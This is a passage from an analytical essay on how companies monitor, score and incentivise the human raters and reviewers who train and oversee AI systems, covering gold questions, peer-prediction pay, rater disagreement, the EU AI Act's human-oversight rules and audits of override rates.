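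Prat's argument also depends on the observer. The distinction between choices and results is most useful when the observer wants the right answer and can eventually find out what it was. A government that wants to win its case will not be impressed by a judge's skill in ruling against it, so showing it the results would only increase the pressure on the judge.

### What outsiders lose when votes are secret

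A Luxembourg judgment that all 15 judges of a Grand Chamber support looks the same as one decided by eight votes to seven. Outsiders also can't tell whether a minority was persuaded, gave up or never spoke.

When dissents aren't published, lawyers can't see which precedents are fragile, and later judges don't get the outvoted judges' best arguments in a form they can use. A dissenting judge who is later proved right has no public record of it. Confidentiality terms that keep outside AI testers from publishing their disagreements create the same uncertainty.

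Secrecy also prevents people from checking whether it works. Voeten and Stiansen could look for favouritism in Strasbourg because each judge's votes were public, which is partly why there is better evidence for Strasbourg's arrangement than for Luxembourg's. Nobody can run the same test in Luxembourg, so the claim that secrecy keeps those judges independent depends on interviews, the court's record of ruling against governments, and reasoning about incentives.

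A court could publish the number of votes on each side without the names. This would distinguish a narrow ruling from a unanimous one and give the minority some protection, although a unanimous count would still reveal how everyone voted. The court could also publish dissents anonymously, but a judge with a recognisable style might prefer not to write one. Researchers would still need names to check whether a judge favours their own government. A court could release the names after the judges have left, much as the Federal Reserve delays its transcripts. Judges' votes could then no longer threaten their current term, but could still hurt their chances of getting another job.

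## Scoring the people who rate AI outputs

Raters of AI outputs also vote in secret from the public, but their employer can see every answer and how long it took, and decides whether they get another project. If we apply the formula for pressure on international judges, p × r × V, to raters, then p, the chance that someone with power over their job learns of an unwelcome answer, is close to 1.

### How companies organise and watch the work

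Most raters don't work for the company whose model they train. Google, for example, relies on contractors such as GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on Google's products. Pay started at $16 an hour, or $20 for "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes a newer arrangement in which Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for gig work.

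The developer may still control how raters are assessed. In Fortune (2024), raters of Google's search results wrote that Google set their time limits and decided which ratings counted as correct when grading them. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, people rating Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer.

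Written guidelines also cover what raters should do when a prompt is outside their expertise. According to Android Authority, raters of Google's Gemini models once had instructions to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or maths. Later, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. The note is useful if the developer gives such ratings less weight, but if only the rating reaches the training data, a layperson's guess about medicine counts as much as a doctor's judgment.

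Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate, while forbidding them from asking each other too many questions. Even a moderator who is right exactly 97% of the time would miss that target by chance on about 35% of 100-item samples. Stopping raters from conferring can be justified, because independent answers are more informative. But GlobalLogic introduced its restrictions during a union campaign, and they also make it harder for raters to discover that a guideline confuses everyone.

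In January 2025, as part of that campaign, union members sent about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later, the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, who had helped distribute the survey, complained to Hitachi and lost his job about four hours after the head of human resources replied. He told Fortune (2025) that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired". GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said working conditions were Hitachi's responsibility.

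These disputes were about pay and conditions, not about how to rate an answer. But raters who saw colleagues dismissed for complaining probably did not feel free to say that the guidelines were wrong.

Freelance platforms also monitor their workers' screens. Mercor requires its contractors to run Insightful, a program that logs their time and takes a few screenshots an hour while the timer is on. Mercor looks for long idle periods, shared accounts, and work that "does not reflect genuine effort or reasoning". It can cut or reverse pay, remove people from a project, or suspend them from the platform. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had told the tutors who train its chatbot to install tracking software.

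Insightful advertises two further uses of its data at Mercor. Its program alerts managers when someone's activity "deviates from defined norms", which is close to treating a judge's unusual statistics as a warning sign. It also shows how the top 10% of contractors work, so that managers can get everyone else to copy them. This is a sales pitch, and Mercor may do less than it describes. Copying the top 10% would help if managers chose them for careful rating, but it would spread skimming if they were chosen for speed.

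Tracking is reasonable evidence that a contractor was at the computer but poor evidence of careful judgment, because a screenshot can't show whether someone read both answers, and a rater who stops typing to think may look idle. Paying for quality can partly correct for this. A Mercor listing for insurance experts offers roughly $1,150 to $1,450 per task, depending on quality, with a weekly bonus for top performers. But a bonus for beating colleagues gives experts less reason to help each other, and Mercor still needs a way to measure quality.

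### Raters who ask a chatbot

Mercor lets contractors use chatbots to correct grammar and lightly adjust phrasing, but forbids using them to judge a model's answers or write the reasons for a rating. iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* gives two reasons for a similar ban at another data company: AI-generated text makes the training data less reliable, and pasting a client's material into a chatbot can breach confidentiality.

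Many people probably break such rules. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of people on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both figures describe writing by general crowd workers rather than vetted experts, so the rate among professional raters could be quite different.

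Mercor tells its contractors that it is generally obvious whether a person or a model wrote something. That seems too confident, and it doesn't help when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers, because there is no writing to judge. Screenshots can catch a chatbot open in another window but not one on the rater's phone. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and explicitly telling workers not to use chatbots. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, these measures reduce chatbot use but don't end it.

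Employers can cause the same problem by showing raters an AI's suggested label to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people, who produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the AI's.

The researchers then used the assisted labels to evaluate models. For some labels, a model's F1 score rose by as much as 0.56. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For example, if raters working alone would agree with a model on 60% of items, and they accept its suggestion on half of the rest, its measured accuracy rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed. When a company lets raters consult the model they are testing, the model's score partly reflects its own suggestions.

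### Gold questions and the careful raters who fail them

Employers mix gold questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance, into ordinary work to test raters' judgment rather than the time they spend on it. They remove or retrain anyone who scores too low. But the scores are noisy, because even careful raters make some mistakes. The table shows how often raters would fall below a cut-off of 85% on questions with two possible answers.

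| Rater's true accuracy | Gold questions | Of which have a wrong gold answer | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 4% |
| 90% | 20 | 0 | 13% |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 30% |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 87% |

With 100 sound questions, the test catches most of the raters who are right only 80% of the time, and wrongly fails about 40 in every 1,000 who are right 90% of the time. But if the employer repeats the test every month and removes people after one failure, it will remove nearly 40% of those good raters within a year.

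With five wrong gold answers, about 300 in every 1,000 good raters fail. A careful rater usually answers those five questions correctly but is marked wrong, so the expected score falls from 90 to 86, barely above the cut-off. These questions are also most likely to penalise people who know more than whoever wrote the gold answers.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. A rater with 10,000 labels would get 100 gold questions, but one with 400 labels would get only 20, and the table shows how unreliable a score based on 20 questions can be. This matters for contractors whose projects last only a few days.

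### Choosing gold questions for AI answers

There is often no correct answer to which of two chatbot responses is better, unlike whether an image contains a zebra. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold questions should therefore have nearly certain answers, and should look like ordinary items. Otherwise raters can spot the gold questions and concentrate only on those.

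They propose using a preference model to select the pairs where it is most confident which answer people will choose. On the tenth of items where it was most confident, the model they tested matched the recorded human choice more than 90% of the time in most datasets. That is good, but several gold answers in every 100 could still be doubtful. They suggest that human experts filter the list further, and the 30% failure rate in the table is a strong reason to do so.

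An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared these realistic questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The realistic questions were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. However, the sample was small, and the result doesn't show that the questions make raters work harder.

Gold questions chosen only because their answers are near-certain tend to be easy, so a rater who handles easy items well and guesses on difficult ones can get a perfect score. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that richer tasks need partial credit, because a translation, for example, can be good in several ways and slightly wrong in many more. Giving partial credit takes expert time, which employers hoped to save by using gold questions.

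Raters also learn to recognise gold questions that are repeated too often. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) placed three checks among every 58 image questions and wrote 11,290 different ones so that nobody could memorise them. Another approach is to hide the exact pass marks, as *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) did "to encourage good behavior" when it tested workers who were looking for errors in summaries.

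If raters know the pass mark, they may do just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that a self-interested rater's effort falls towards the cut-off as an employer adds gold questions. A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, which makes it safer for a rater to be a little less careful. Suppose the cut-off is 85%. A rater who is right only 87% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing a test with 1,000 gold questions, which is slightly better than the chance a rater who is right 90% of the time has on a test with 100.

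Raising pay steadily with measured quality, instead of offering a pass-or-fail bonus, reduces this problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between the employer's actual payoff and the payoff with perfect information. If n is the number of items checked, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily with quality, but only as 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the gap to a quarter under the first rule, but only to a bit less than half under the bonus. The results assume that raters weigh only money against effort, so they leave out pride in the work.

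### What agreement scores measure

Employers who have no gold answers often compare raters with each other. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people agree, but this can mislead when one answer is much more common. If two raters each call 10% of outputs harmful, at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

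If the two raters agree on 90% of items and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If half of the items had been harmful outputs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Kappa measures agreement within a group of raters on a particular task, and a low value may mean careless raters, vague guidelines or items that reasonable people see differently. Using agreement becomes riskier when an employer turns it into a personal score. The summary study kept workers whose answers were close to the majority's and removed one who worked very fast and gave answers far from the majority's. Removing that person was probably right, since the speed was independent evidence of carelessness.

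Disagreement alone is weaker evidence. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. When they split two to one, the person in the minority is right with probability 1 − p. Penalizing that person would therefore punish a correct answer 10% of the time on easy items, where p is 90%, and 40% of the time on hard items, where p is 60%. A majority of colleagues can also be wrong for a shared reason, just as an average of judges under the same pressure can be.

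### Why agreement pay rewards copying

Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to hide a minority view. Suppose raters privately think 70% of a batch of outputs are acceptable (A) and 30% are harmful (B). A rater who sees B on some item has a little evidence that others will see it too, and expects a randomly chosen peer to say B with probability 0.4. If the employer pays 1 for a match, the rater earns 0.4 on average by reporting B and 0.6 by falsely reporting A.

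One remedy is to pay more for matching on a rare answer, by dividing the reward by how common the answer is.

| What the rater saw | Report | Plain agreement | Reward divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B (honest) | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 |
| B | A | 0.60 | 0.60 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 |
| A | A (honest) | 0.74 | 0.74 ÷ 0.7 = 1.06 |
| A | B | 0.26 | 0.26 ÷ 0.3 = 0.86 |

A rater now does best by reporting honestly, whatever they saw, provided that the other raters are honest. The employer never needs to know the right answer. Economists and computer scientists call this family of methods peer prediction because it uses each person's report to predict someone else's.

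Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is a relative of these methods. Each person gives an answer and also estimates how many others will choose each answer. The main part of the score is

log(actual share of the answer / predicted share of the answer)

If people predict on average that 20% will say B, and 30% do, everyone who said B scores log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If the other 70% said A, when the average prediction was 80%, they score about −0.13. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than others do, so each person's best chance of giving a surprisingly popular answer is to give their own opinion. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

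### How raters can beat peer prediction

In both methods, a rater does best by being honest if the other raters are honest. Honest reporting is therefore what game theorists call an equilibrium, but there are other equilibria that give the employer no information. If the employer uses fixed frequencies from an earlier batch and every rater always reports B, each earns 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, per item, while honest raters in the example average only 1.14.

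The employer can prevent that by recalculating the frequencies from the current answers. If everybody says B, its frequency is 1 and so is the reward, which is less than honest raters get. But raters could agree to call every long answer harmful. If half the answers are long, the raters always match, each label has a frequency of 0.5, and everyone earns 2. They don't need to plan this if length is what each of them notices first.

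Experiments suggest the danger is real. In 2014, Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams had people play a repeated online game with peer-prediction payments. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, but most people told the truth when their pay didn't depend on their peers' answers.

Bayesian truth serum did better in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec. Some respondents were told that the scoring rule would increase a donation to charity if they answered honestly. Of these, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. But the psychologists answered once and had no easy way to coordinate, whereas AI raters answer thousands of similar items and may share a chat channel.

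Bonuses cause another difficulty, because most peer-prediction methods make honesty the best strategy only on average. In the example, an honest report of B scores 3.33 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while reporting A scores 1.43 with probability 0.6. If the employer pays a flat bonus for any score above 1, the rater has a 60% chance of getting it by lying and a 40% chance by being honest. Adding up scores over many items before applying the cut-off reduces this problem.

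Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. They found that no existing method provides this without strong assumptions, but their own does for questions with two possible answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends the search to rankings. In simulations, honest rankings scored higher than random ones. Real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi generally did too, but that test assumed that people had ranked honestly, and nobody was trying to earn money by gaming it.

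Developers have also begun to apply the idea to the models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when no reliable supervisor is available. It proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy once there are enough participants. Halving the possible gain from lying requires slightly more than twice as many participants. However, copies of one model may share blind spots, so they could agree for the wrong reasons, as raters do when they all judge answers by length.

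It is unclear whether any large rating company pays people this way. A simpler step is to pay raters a fixed fee instead of paying for agreement, so that they at least have no financial reason to copy the majority.

### When disagreement carries information

Paying raters to agree with one another can do harm because much of their disagreement about AI answers isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public collections of human preferences in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Even so, major public datasets have either used one rater per item or merged the raters' answers into a consensus.

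Collecting more ratings doesn't make this kind of disagreement disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews earlier work that found this even when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds like a matter of logic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the variation in such labels into item difficulty, each rater's habits, and the fit between particular raters. Some pairs of raters consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. Random mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern, so the raters probably read the sentences in different but stable ways.

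In safety work, disagreements between raters sometimes follow demographic lines. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examined which harmful combinations of prompt and AI-made image a company would miss if it hired raters from only one group. For every type of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 more combinations than men, and they also flagged most of those that men flagged. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups had marked safe. More flags don't prove that an image is harmful, but a company that used only the majority label would not know to investigate.

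People can also use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra and Rastogi, 2025) presents measures of how strongly a group's scores respond to the severity of a violation. If one group reserves the top score for extreme cases, its average will be low even if it sees the same harms. Comparing each person's raw score with the overall average would then count this different use of the scale as an error.

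*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed national samples in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, asking people to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Preferences differed widely within each country but followed similar distributions across countries, so hiring a few raters in each country would not be enough to capture that variety.

The same study found that raters can't express a preference if none of the options reflects it. When a single model produced several answers in the usual way, the answers were so alike that standard training methods failed to learn a preference for more traditional values, even when every label favoured those values. High agreement among raters can therefore result from the answers their employer showed them.

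### Training on the full spread of answers

A developer can preserve information about disagreement among raters by training or testing a model on the share of raters who chose each label. Suppose 70% of raters call an output harmful. One model gives a 60% probability that it is harmful and another gives 100%. Both match the majority, so a test with a single correct label scores them equally. Researchers use the Manhattan distance in shared competitions on this problem. It adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, which gives 0.2 for the first model (0.1 for each label) and 0.6 for the second.

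Preserving disagreement among raters can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), a model trained on data that preserved disagreement reduced toxic output 53% more than one trained on majority votes. The researchers conclude that apparent noise may be "an essential safety signal". This fits the image study, where minorities of raters saw harms that others missed. But a minority with strict standards can also flag harmless things, so a developer would need to check that the model hadn't become less useful.

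### How much of it is plain error

Others attribute much disagreement to poor work or poor instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that raters disagree even on simple, objective tasks, because they lose concentration, misread unclear guidelines or press the wrong button. An employer can usually fix this by correcting the mistakes or rewriting the guidelines. The researchers accept that disagreement is worth keeping when a task draws on people's beliefs and experience, and want developers to decide beforehand how subjective each task is.

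There is also good evidence that some disagreement among raters is error. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites noise above 20% in many preference datasets, although such figures can include differences of taste. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 US crowd workers labelling tasks from published political research. The workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as one would expect if disagreement were informative. But their agreement with the original human labels was low even on tasks that other people labelled reliably. Language models came about as close to the human labels as other people did.

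Both sides can be right, because the same set of labels can contain honest minority views and careless clicks. Treating the two alike is a mistake, because an employer who keeps every minority answer trains the model partly on noise, and one who deletes them all loses the warnings that a varied group of raters can give.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discount careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the truth, the model recovered it better than traditional methods did. But the model needs the right groups. A lone toxicologist who spots a dangerous answer may look like a careless rater unless the company has recorded that expertise.

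### Repeat items and written reasons

A more direct test is to show a rater the same item twice, some time apart, and see whether the answer changes. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this for preference data because, unlike comparison with an expert, it doesn't penalise raters for having different tastes.

Comparing raters with an expert can require far more items than checking whether they repeat their own answers. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every item, and the expert is as likely as anyone to be in the minority. Even a careful rater will match the expert only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone tossing a coin will match 50% of the time. An employer would need to check around 400 items to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error each way. If careful raters always repeat their own answers, five repeated items are enough, because the coin-tosser has only a 3% chance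 of giving the same answer on all five.

Few people are that consistent. If a rater concentrates on a share η of items and guesses on the rest, the chance of giving the same answer twice is (1 + η²)/2. That is about 90% for a rater who concentrates on nine items in ten and about 63% for one who concentrates on half. Careful raters may also change their minds when two answers are equally good, so an employer should avoid repeating those items.

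A rater can be consistent and still rate badly. For example, a rater who always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. The employer can detect this by showing the same pair again with the order swapped. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always asks the same chatbot which to pick, is harder to catch.

Written reasons help with these cases. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave the same prompts to several raters and collected explanations in their own words. A developer can read such explanations to see whether the minority noticed something the majority overlooked. Reasons take time to write, and raters can have a chatbot invent them, so it makes sense to ask for them only on a sample of items and wherever raters disagree.

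Disputed items usually go to an adjudicator, a more experienced person who picks the final label. Adjudicators should also be able to record that the guideline was unclear or that both views were reasonable. Without those options, they reduce genuine disagreement to a single label, and raters learn to guess which label the adjudicator prefers.

### Gold answers that raters can challenge

Employers can find bad gold answers with little extra work by counting how many raters miss each gold question. If 20 raters who are each right 90% of the time answer a sound gold question, about two will miss it. The chance that ten or more miss it is below one in 100,000, if their mistakes are independent. If the gold answer is wrong, about 18 will be marked wrong. Someone should therefore reread any question that half the good raters miss, and restore the lost points if the raters were right. Nobody should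 delete the question before this check, because it might be a valid trick question that most people get wrong.

This method won't help when a gold answer looks right to most raters and only a specialist can see the fault. To catch those faults, employers need to show raters which questions they failed and give them a way to object. A revealed question no longer works as a secret test, so employers need a steady supply of new ones. They should also keep objections out of the rater's score, or raters will object only when they are sure to win.

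Telling raters about their mistakes may improve their work more than scoring them secretly. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers drew boxes around objects in images, and their accuracy fell as the number of objects grew. Of several standard quality controls, only visible gold questions improved the results, by giving workers regular feedback on their accuracy. Refined versions raised accuracy by 7% over the baseline. The gain may be smaller for AI raters, because drawing a box has a much clearer right answer than judging a chatbot's output.

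The employer can then wait for repeated failures before penalizing a rater. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, researchers never rejected work over a single failed check, because the rater might have slipped once or the check might have been ambiguous. If a good rater has a 4% chance of failing a 100-question test, the chance of failing two separate tests in a row is 0.16%, or fewer than two good raters in 1,000. A rater who is right only 80% of the time would still fail both about three-quarters of the time. A good rater is much more likely to fail twice if the same five wrong gold answers appear in both tests, so the employer should use new questions the second time.

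## Checking the people who review AI and platform decisions

A reviewer's mistake can affect someone the same day, for example when a recruiter accepts an AI system's rejection of a good candidate, whereas a rater's careless answer is one of thousands that shape a model. The EU has made human review a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges apply the law.

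### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act splits the duty between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that check for police, border, migration and asylum work.

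The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but otherwise leaves the deployer largely free to organise the work. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these could provide much of the data it needs to measure its reviewers.

None of this applies yet. Most of it was due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

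Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it covers quality management. Deployers still have no official standard for effective human review.

The Act also doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that's enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of automation bias, such as the setting reviewers work in. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. A deployer can show that its reviewers attended a course, but a reviewer who knows about the bias may still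 have it.

### Why reviewers need checking

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. US crash investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The company had also recently reduced the crew from two people to one. An article in The Parliament Magazine uses Herzberg's death to argue that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

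Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse, because agencies and vendors can blame the reviewer when a flawed algorithm causes harm. Green proposes that an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence before the agency could go ahead.

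In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) has the same doubts but focuses on the design of institutions. Reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, so he recommends planning for their failure, much as courts use twelve jurors partly in case some are corrupt. His proposals include sharing decisions and rotating auditors so that they don't depend on pleasing one client. He accepts that rotation has a drawback, because auditors need time to learn how a system works.

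A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. But if both trust the same misleading explanation from the AI system, they may still miss 30%. Each may also read less carefully because there is another reviewer.

### Experiments on people who check AI advice

Evidence published since Green's article supports much of his pessimism. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will probably fall into the second group. Review could still be justified, since a reviewer who slightly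 lowers average accuracy might prevent a rare disaster.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms where they needed to disagree with the suggestion.

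In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They may still have checked both kinds of advice poorly. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

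Reviewers may also get worse with time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI by doing the work that AI now does for them. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28% before. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. But if skill does fade, a test passed at hiring is weak evidence of how well a reviewer works two years later.

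### Why an override rate needs an error rate

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether people detect errors, override wrong outputs and follow the agreed procedure, and by long-term results. Overrides are the easiest of these to count, since the system's log usually records them.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and overrides 20, or 2%.

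| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | Best possible result from 20 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Catches 20 and misses 80 |
| 2% | 20 | Catches all 20 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Catches 5 and overturns 15 correct outputs |

The same rate is poor in the first row and excessive in the last. Even in the middle row it proves nothing, because all 20 overrides could have hit correct outputs. In general,

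override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. A manager who knows only the total can't work out d or f.

To estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, an independent auditor has to read a sample of the accepted outputs as well as the overridden ones. Suppose the auditor finds that 15 of the 20 overrides were right, then reads 200 of the 980 accepted outputs and finds four wrong. At that rate, all 980 would contain about 20 errors, so the reviewer caught 15 out of roughly 35, or 43%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four errors, and the true number missed could easily be 10 or 40.

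If managers set a minimum override rate, reviewers can meet it with trivial corrections. The target also goes out of date whenever the system changes. If an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who must still override 8% of outputs has to overturn at least 60 correct outputs in every 1,000 reviewed.

Pressure to accept a system's output is probably more common than pressure to override it. The EDPS warns that reviewers may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Reviewers can blame the machine if they wrongly accept its output, but not if they wrongly override it. A low override rate can therefore mean that the system is good, that reviewers are inattentive, or that they are afraid to override it.

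### Time per decision

Timing is most useful for showing that a review can't have happened. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to study a patient's file. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment.

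Above that sort of minimum, a reviewer's average time per case is much less informative. One reviewer might spend 30 seconds on each of 900 easy cases and five and a half minutes on each of 100 hard ones. Another might spend a minute on every case. Both average a minute, but the first seems to be noticing which cases are hard. Managers would learn more from how a reviewer's time varies between cases than from the average.

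A minimum review time is easy to game, since a reviewer can leave a case open and do something else. A maximum is more harmful because it pushes reviewers towards accepting the AI's answer, which is nearly always the quickest option. An override often requires a written explanation, so each disagreement leaves a reviewer on a quota with less time for other cases. Employers could remove this disincentive by leaving overridden cases out of the time figures.

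### Agreement with a later audit

An audit, in which someone rereads a decision after the reviewer has made it, comes closer to measuring whether the decision was right. It works best when the auditor can't see the AI's suggestion or the reviewer's answer, since either could sway the auditor. Auditing a random sample also avoids the problem with court remands, which cover only decisions that somebody appealed.

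Scoring reviewers by their overall agreement with the auditor can still reward inattention. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with a perfect auditor 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs will agree only 97.8% of the time. Yet the careful reviewer lets through two errors in every 1,000 outputs instead of ten. Auditors should therefore report missed errors and mistaken overrides separately, and managers should decide how much worse one is than the other.

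Appeals can serve as an audit that takes little extra work, if somebody looks at the pattern of outcomes. Laux mentions a Colombian cartoon about police violence that Meta removed from Facebook. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, restored it in 2022. A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then automatically removed hundreds of matching posts. According to the Board, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. That pattern was clear evidence of the mistake, but Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case.

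### Facebook's moderators and the auditor's answer

The best-known account of reviewers under an accuracy target is Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor*, published by The Verge in February 2019. It describes a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the contractor Cognizant employed moderators to decide which Facebook posts broke the rules. Each made around 1,500 decisions a week. A Cognizant auditor rechecked 50 or 60 of them, and Facebook staff rechecked some of the auditor's rulings. These checks produced an accuracy score, with a target of 95%. Moderators also lost points if they correctly removed a post but cited the wrong rule.

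The score measured agreement with the auditor rather than accuracy. Suppose an auditor is right 95% of the time when choosing between removing a post and leaving it up. A perfect moderator would then score 95% on average, exactly the target. A moderator who is also right 95% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the auditor's, would average 90.5%. A moderator with the same accuracy could average more than that only by sharing more of the auditor's mistakes.

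This gives moderators a reason to guess what the auditor will say. If a moderator thinks a post is bullying but knows that the auditor treats such posts as jokes, leaving it up protects the score. Newton describes moderators trying to reach a consensus on difficult posts after events such as mass shootings, and managers walking the floor to correct them when they agreed on the wrong answer. The account doesn't show how often moderators followed the auditor's view over their own. Consistency is a legitimate goal, because users should get the same treatment whoever reads their post, but moderators who try to match the auditor may stop reporting that a rule makes no sense.

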